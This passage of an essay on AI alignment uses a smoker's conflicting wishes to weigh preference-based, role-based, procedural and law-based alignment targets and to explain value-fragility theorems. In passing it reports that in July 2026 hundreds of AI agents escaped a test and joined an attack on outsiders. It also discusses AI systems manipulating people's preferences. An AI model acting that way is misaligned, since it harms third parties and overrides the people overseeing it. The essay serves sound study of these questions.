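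Shortening the period over which the system plans removes some incentives to influence people but can create others. The ratings alone also can't show which influence is bad. The same ratings would fit a boy named Bob who hates piano practice until he has learned to play and then loves it, and many people would approve of a teacher who persisted. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a general theory of how to help.

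Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will influence what people want and try to set limits on how. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and abstract values. The system tries to improve its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, but only by policies that satisfy certain constraints. The constraint on conflict between the layers is

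J_coh(τ) = Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh.

τ is a whole course of events, and the sum runs over its time steps t. D_coh measures how much the layers conflict at each step, given the person's preferences θₜ and her situation sₜ, which includes her beliefs. The discount γ, at most 1, can give later conflict less weight, and ε_coh is the most total conflict the designers will tolerate.

One measure of disagreement that Kanwal and Tran suggest is 0 when two layers recommend the same thing and 1 when they are completely opposed. Suppose the smoker's short-term wants favour smoking with probability 0.9 and her values favour it with probability 0.1. The disagreement is then about 0.53 each evening, or 3.7 over seven evenings without discounting. If the weekly limit is 2, the assistant is not allowed to follow a policy that leads to such a week. If keeping cigarettes out of the house lowered the first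 probability to 0.5, the weekly total would fall to about 1.0, which is within the limit.

But the constraint doesn't favour quitting. If the assistant persuaded her to value smoking, so that both layers gave it a probability of 0.9, the disagreement would fall to 0. Quitting might even push the disagreement over the limit, because cravings can be strongest in the first week. So the formula allows some disagreement within a person, but it treats removing her wish to quit the same as removing her craving.

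Kanwal and Tran's other constraints are meant to prevent that kind of result. The system must not make her factual beliefs less accurate, which rules out lying to her about her lungs. It must limit how far and how fast it shifts her preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline policy. It must also avoid courses of events that she would reject in hindsight, and preserve her options when it is unsure what she wants. These constraints help, but a limit on influence also restricts an assistant that is helping her to stop wanting cigarettes. Kanwal and Tran concede that using no intervention as the baseline is inadequate for addiction. Somebody still has to decide which changes count as improvements, and that decision can reintroduce paternalism. They present the formulas as a sketch and leave the measures and limits open.

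### Judging the assistant by its role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues doubt that preferences should be the target of alignment. Preferences change and depend on context, so it is unclear what being aligned with them means when they conflict. They propose that an AI system should instead meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in those standards should negotiate them. A system with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job, and a general assistant would try to live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

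This makes the smoker's request easier to handle, because different systems can properly respond to it in different ways. A shop's website can sell cigarettes to any adult who orders them. A stop-smoking programme should refuse her request if she joined it for that purpose. Neither response depends on knowing her true preferences, so the approach works for people who are thoroughly divided.

A general assistant is the difficult case because people disagree about what a good one would do. Some would want it to place the order without comment, while others would want it to remind her of what she said that morning. Whoever writes the standard could also abuse it. A tobacco company might define a good assistant as one that never mentions health, and a health insurer might prefer one that constantly does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a research agenda rather than a finished standard. Still, people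 can read and dispute a published standard more easily than preferences that a system has supposedly found in someone.

A good assistant could also let the smoker decide in advance how it should treat her later requests. She might tell it in the morning to hold any cigarette order for a day, then ask her whether she still wants it. If she has the present bias described earlier, she would choose a cigarette she could smoke at once but not one that would arrive the next day, so she would probably cancel. A delay is also safer than the permanent refusal Alice requested, because a smoker with good reason to change her mind, as she might have in the week her father was dying, would still get her cigarettes, but a day late.

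She authorized this arrangement herself, and it doesn't require the assistant to change what she wants. But it gives her morning self some power over her evening self, and the assistant would need a rule for what to do if she cancelled the delay at half past eight.

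## Does imperfect human alignment support alignment research or undermine it?

Nobody has a complete rule for which of the smoker's requests an assistant should follow. Alignment researchers tend to see a gap like this as a problem to solve, while some critics see it as a sign that alignment research has no definite goal.

The case for alignment research starts from people's lapses. Someone clever enough to run a hospital may still smoke a cigarette she thinks she shouldn't. If intelligence doesn't reliably make people do what they themselves think best, we can't count on it to make an AI do what other people think best, so somebody has to align the AI deliberately.

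The last step needs more support, because most people behave tolerably well although nobody has solved human alignment. The economist Robin Hanson argues in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that ordinary incentives will make AI behave tolerably well too. Companies test their systems because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment those systems cause. Economists, he says, think people obey the law mainly because they fear punishment and disapproval, rather than out of altruism or moral principle. If so, we could tolerate imperfect values in machines too, as long as something external constrains their behavior.

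This may not work at the speed and scale of AI. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) points out that human institutions adapt slowly. Airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre roughly a hundredfold, even though everyone involved badly wanted planes to be safe. If AI agents took a billion important actions a day and failed as rarely as flights do, they would still fail about 62 times a day. Großmann adds that a system able to replicate itself could spread a single failure widely. The smoker and her neighbour give in on different evenings, but copies of a model share weaknesses, so a situation that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

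Deterrence also requires somebody strong enough to punish. Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes for granted that laws protecting people would still work if AIs had most of the hard power. Even today, the incentives aren't always enough. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents inside their test in July 2026, but hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

### When people's judgement gives out

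Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argues that human values may have the same weaknesses as machine-learning systems. An image classifier can do well on pictures like those it learned from but badly on unfamiliar ones, and an attacker can design a picture to fool it. People's moral instincts also developed in a narrow range of situations, and Dai suspects that they work sensibly only within that range.

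Suppose someone is playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. May she turn it off? Does it help if she saves the game first but never intends to resume it? What if an identical copy is also running? Most people have no settled answers. Refusing to turn anything off is also risky, since it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

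The player's problem differs from akrasia. The smoker has a clear judgement and doesn't follow it. More self-control wouldn't help the player, because she has no judgement she can rely on.

An AI sincerely trying to help could put everybody in the player's position. It might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt. While trying to find out what they most wanted, it might come across arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive. Other people's AIs might look for such arguments on purpose. Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage, because an AI can easily check whether someone has adopted a belief but can't easily tell manipulation from useful discussion.

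Researchers who replied to Dai mostly agreed that people would judge badly in some situations, but some doubted that the problem was so widespread. One pointed out that people can notice when a situation is strange and reason about it explicitly, and that such reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved. Another trusted instinct more than reflection, arguing that people whose grand theory of society implies killing a whole class of people should listen to the feeling that this is wrong. Dai came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other, although both can fail in the same direction.

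Someone else asked how a person's values could be mistaken by the standard of those same values. Dai answered that people's responses to very unfamiliar situations may be close to random, and that we shouldn't treat a random response as what somebody really values. People's unstable answers about who should get a kidney offer some support for this, though those cases were difficult rather than wholly unfamiliar.

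If Dai is right, researchers need to do more than make AI obedient, because an AI that did exactly what people asked could still help them do something terrible. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, go further and say that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences "could just as easily cause catastrophe as prevent it". This is an objection to using human preferences as the alignment target, not to alignment in general. Dale and Saad argue that anyone choosing a target must deal with the possibility that natural selection may have shaped some of our values in ways that give us reason to distrust them.

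### A target that moves

Großmann concludes that alignment is not well defined because human values vary and are unstable. Someone has to decide what the target should be, find out what people actually want, and keep up as their wants change. For example, if daily contact with AI systems makes people more willing to let the systems act independently, conduct that would once have counted as misaligned may become acceptable.

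Judging alignment by results doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It would have been doing what its users wanted. If Transformers later caused severe harm, a critic could call that AI misaligned in hindsight. Großmann wants people to set the target beforehand, just as negligence law judges an action by what people could have known at the time.

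Disagreement over what AI should be aligned to depends little on weakness of will. People who always did what they thought best would still disagree with each other, and their grandchildren would disagree with them. Lapses like the smoker's add the problem of deciding which of one person's wishes to serve.

One reply is that people don't have to agree on values to agree on how to settle their differences. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* holds that the main task is not to find the true moral principles but to find fair ones that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling build on this by proposing that AI should be aligned with principles that result from a fair process. They reject both human intentions and the popular formula "helpful, honest and harmless" as targets, because both give too little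 guidance when several parties are involved and neither justifies an AI's actions to the people they affect. If the smoker shares a flat with someone who has asthma, the two may never agree about smoking, but they might agree that each gets a say in what their shared assistant orders.

Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for a single correct set of values, but objects that it only moves the problem to defining a fair process. That's true, but the new problem may be easier. People who disagree deeply about justice still run courts and can often agree that a particular trial was unfair. LaCroix objects instead that agreement on a procedure leaves other sources of misalignment in place. Once the flatmates have agreed on a rule, somebody still has to build an assistant that follows it, which is a job for alignment research.

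Other critics say that talk of "solving" alignment is a category mistake, like expecting a scientific paper to solve marriage. People and AI systems will both keep changing, so alignment would need continual maintenance. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects a final solution, but it applies equally to health. Doctors disagree about what counts as healthy at ninety, their standards have changed over the centuries, and hardly anybody is in perfect health. Medicine is still worth doing, and it has solved some problems completely, such as smallpox. Alignment comes in degrees, as health and accuracy do. Every map leaves things out and roads change, but a map with a bridge in the wrong place is worse than one without that mistake.

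Most of the critics don't want the research to stop. Großmann says that much of it gives useful insight into how models fail, and worries mainly that waiting for a complete solution will delay other protections. Some of those protections would be needed even if every model met its alignment target, because aligned systems can do harm together. In one experiment Großmann cites, organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse by ethical criteria.

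### Does the argument condemn people too?

Many warnings about AI depend on the idea that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in a powerful enough agent. Yudkowsky calls this the fragility of value. For example, an AI that had every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with one perfect moment, repeated for ever. Hanson objects that people's values also differ, and that fearing such differences only in machines is a kind of prejudice he calls "othering".

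Carlsmith divides Hanson's case into two claims. The first is that AIs will be more like us than the warnings suggest, because developers will design them to fit into human social roles. Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that an AI that fits into the economy will have human-like values. An employee can fit in well at a company without caring about its purpose.

Hanson also claims that future humans will be less like us than we assume. Values have changed a great deal since ancient Greece, and he thinks competition and accident caused more of that change than reasoning did. Values would keep changing without AI. If it would be a catastrophe for beings with very different values to inherit the world, then it may also be a catastrophe for our distant descendants to inherit it.

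One possible answer is that the Greeks were wrong to hold some of their values and could have come to see this. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps we could have talked him out of it, and then he would be glad that he hadn't fixed our values in advance. Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he denies that reasoning drove the change in values. But as Carlsmith points out, Hanson then seems to be telling us to accept a future that would horrify us even after we fully understood it, and it is unclear why we should.

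In a later essay, Carlsmith makes the charge more strongly than Hanson does. Some of his friends would be content with endless repeated bliss or life inside a pleasant simulation, outcomes that Yudkowsky thinks would destroy nearly everything of value. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They think alike in many ways, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. Someone who took the fragility of value to its limit would trust no one else with the future. He couldn't trust himself tomorrow either, since reading a book or falling in love before then might slightly change what he wants. The smoker's values seem to shift even faster, since in the morning she already wouldn't trust herself with a packet of cigarettes that evening.

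AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* describes a utilitarian and a Christian who work together against poverty. Given far more power, each might create a world that the other would see as a terrible loss. An AI that faithfully served either of them could then be a danger to everyone else, unless enough reflection would bring people to agree, and nobody has shown that it would.

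In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same differences. Human values cover a region rather than a single point, so an AI whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than some other person being in charge. An AI therefore doesn't have to match anyone's values perfectly, but nobody knows how close it has to be.

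Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from judging an agent by how good the universe would be if that agent became all-powerful and rearranged everything to suit its values. People have never had to pass such a test. They get along partly because they share some values, but also because none of them has that much power. But AI could destroy the existing balance of power, and a balance among AIs that were all indifferent to people might leave people with nothing.

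A commenter on the essay argued that if adding powerful beings with different values always made things worse for us, population growth would too. Yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion, even though each person would have a larger share of power in the smaller world. The commenter conceded that AIs could be worse to live alongside than people if the AIs were warlike or united against us.

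So Hanson's charge succeeds against the claim that small differences in values are catastrophic in themselves, but not against the claim that they are dangerous in an agent with nearly unlimited power. Applying the second claim to people doesn't lead to an absurd conclusion, because most of us already think that nobody should have such power.

### What the fragility theorems prove

Theorems can make the claim about power more exact. Cross and colleagues give each possible outcome x a human value f(x) and an AI value g(x). An AI with optimising power k makes outcomes it values more likely, and as k grows without limit, it becomes almost certain to get something close to what it values most. They call g catastrophic if the expected human value falls to the lowest possible level as k grows without limit, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimising.

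In their railway example, people value the four switch settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the AI disagrees only about the last, the collision, which it values at 1. If it starts with equal chances for each setting and then weights them by e^(kg(x)), we get:

| Optimising power k | Chance of a collision | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

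The AI has the same values in every row, and the result gets worse only because it becomes better at getting what it wants.

Cross and colleagues then ask which tests would exclude every catastrophic g. Suppose there are N outcomes, people regard none of them as perfect, and a test ensures that f and g differ on at most a fraction β of them. A catastrophic g can pass whenever β is at least 1/N, so the test can't allow even one disagreement. If people regard m outcomes as perfect and their values have at least three levels, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N, because the AI would have to be wrong about all the perfect outcomes as well as a terrible one. With 1,000 outcomes, 49 of them perfect, a test that kept disagreements below 5% would exclude every catastrophic g.

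When outcomes vary continuously, no such test is strict enough. In the proof, the AI's values are roughly the human values with a spike added at the worst outcome, so the AI values that outcome most. The spike can always be made thin enough for the test to miss.

A third theorem covers an AI that cares about everything people care about but trades these things off differently. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are, yet serve as many meals as possible and leave nobody satisfied. This outcome would be efficient, in the sense that the AI couldn't improve one thing without making the other worse. But if people consider some efficient outcomes terrible, such an AI can pursue one of them.

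These results assume a single agent whose power grows without limit and whom nobody interrupts. The theorems show that catastrophic values can pass the tests, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues say that the function with the spike isn't particularly natural, and that estimating how likely training is to produce such values would require further assumptions about training.

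Grace gives a reason to think that a system that learns human values is unlikely to miss one such as boredom. Leaving boredom out would be like leaving the nose off a face. A child drawing from memory might do that, but systems that learn from many pictures of faces hardly ever do. This is reasonable evidence about systems that imitate what they have learned. It is less reassuring about systems that search hard for whatever they rate highest, because the search could find something they wrongly rate very high, an error that ordinary examples never reveal.

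The theorems don't answer Hanson's charge, because the proofs don't require f to be people's values or g to be a machine's. The same results would follow if f were the smoker's values and g her sister's. Even if the sisters agreed about 99.9% of possible futures, that wouldn't by itself show that either could safely give the other unlimited power. Showing that AIs are more dangerous than people would require evidence about the errors that training tends to produce and the power that AIs will have.

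The results do support Carlsmith's emphasis on power. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit how hard an AI optimises, such as a quantilizer, which picks at random from its best-rated options instead of always taking the top one. If the top option out of 1,000 is a disaster and the other 999 are harmless, a quantilizer that picks from the best 10% will choose the disaster 1% of the time instead of every time, which is still far too often for an AI running a power station.

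### Aims that survive a divided person

The theorems matter most for ambitious alignment, the attempt to build an AI that pursues what people would want on reflection and can therefore run the future without further human input. Such an AI requires a full account of people's values, including how to weigh them against each other. Inner conflict, changing values and unreliable judgement all make that account harder to produce.

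Much alignment research has narrower aims. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes the field as trying to design systems that won't aim to deceive, manipulate or defeat humans. *Safe AI and moral AI* distinguishes an AI that doesn't unduly harm or endanger people from one that behaves according to a plausible morality. The smoker's inconsistency affects the narrow aims much less:

| Aim for her assistant | What somebody has to specify | When her inconsistency matters |
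|---|---|---|
| Not deceiving her | What counts as misleading | Hardly ever |
| Staying within permission | What it may do without asking | When she gives permission and withdraws it the same day |
| Accepting correction | Who may stop it or change it | When she wants to turn off a safeguard in the evening |
| Making her life go as well as possible | Everything she values, and how much | Constantly |

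The assistant can tell a smoker the truth about her lungs whether or not she wants a cigarette at the time, and it can leave her savings alone without knowing which of her desires is the real one.

The two incidents of July 2026 were failures of this narrow kind. Nobody needed a theory of human values to see that the agents shouldn't have attacked outsiders. Großmann accepts that developers can specify some narrow targets, such as limiting an agent to approved actions, and meet them under restricted conditions. But Großmann denies that anybody can guarantee this in general, partly because no procedure can check every possible program for such a property. That doesn't prevent engineers from checking a particular, limited system.

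Narrow aims still require some judgement about values. If the assistant mentions her father's emphysema just as she reaches for her lighter, some people would call that honest and others manipulative. But both groups can agree that the assistant shouldn't invent a test result to frighten her.

Another weakness of accepting correction, as Dai pointed out, is that the AI is only as safe as the people correcting it, who may be among those whose judgement has failed. One safeguard is to make the AI follow rules that also bind its users. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) proposes a law-first approach to alignment. Law suits imperfect people fairly well, since legislators write it for a public that disagrees about values and is sometimes tempted to break the rules. But some laws are bad, and the law leaves most of life to individual choice.

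Smoking is legal for adults, so an assistant could be honest, accept correction, stay within its permissions and obey the law while still ordering cigarettes every time a smoker asked.
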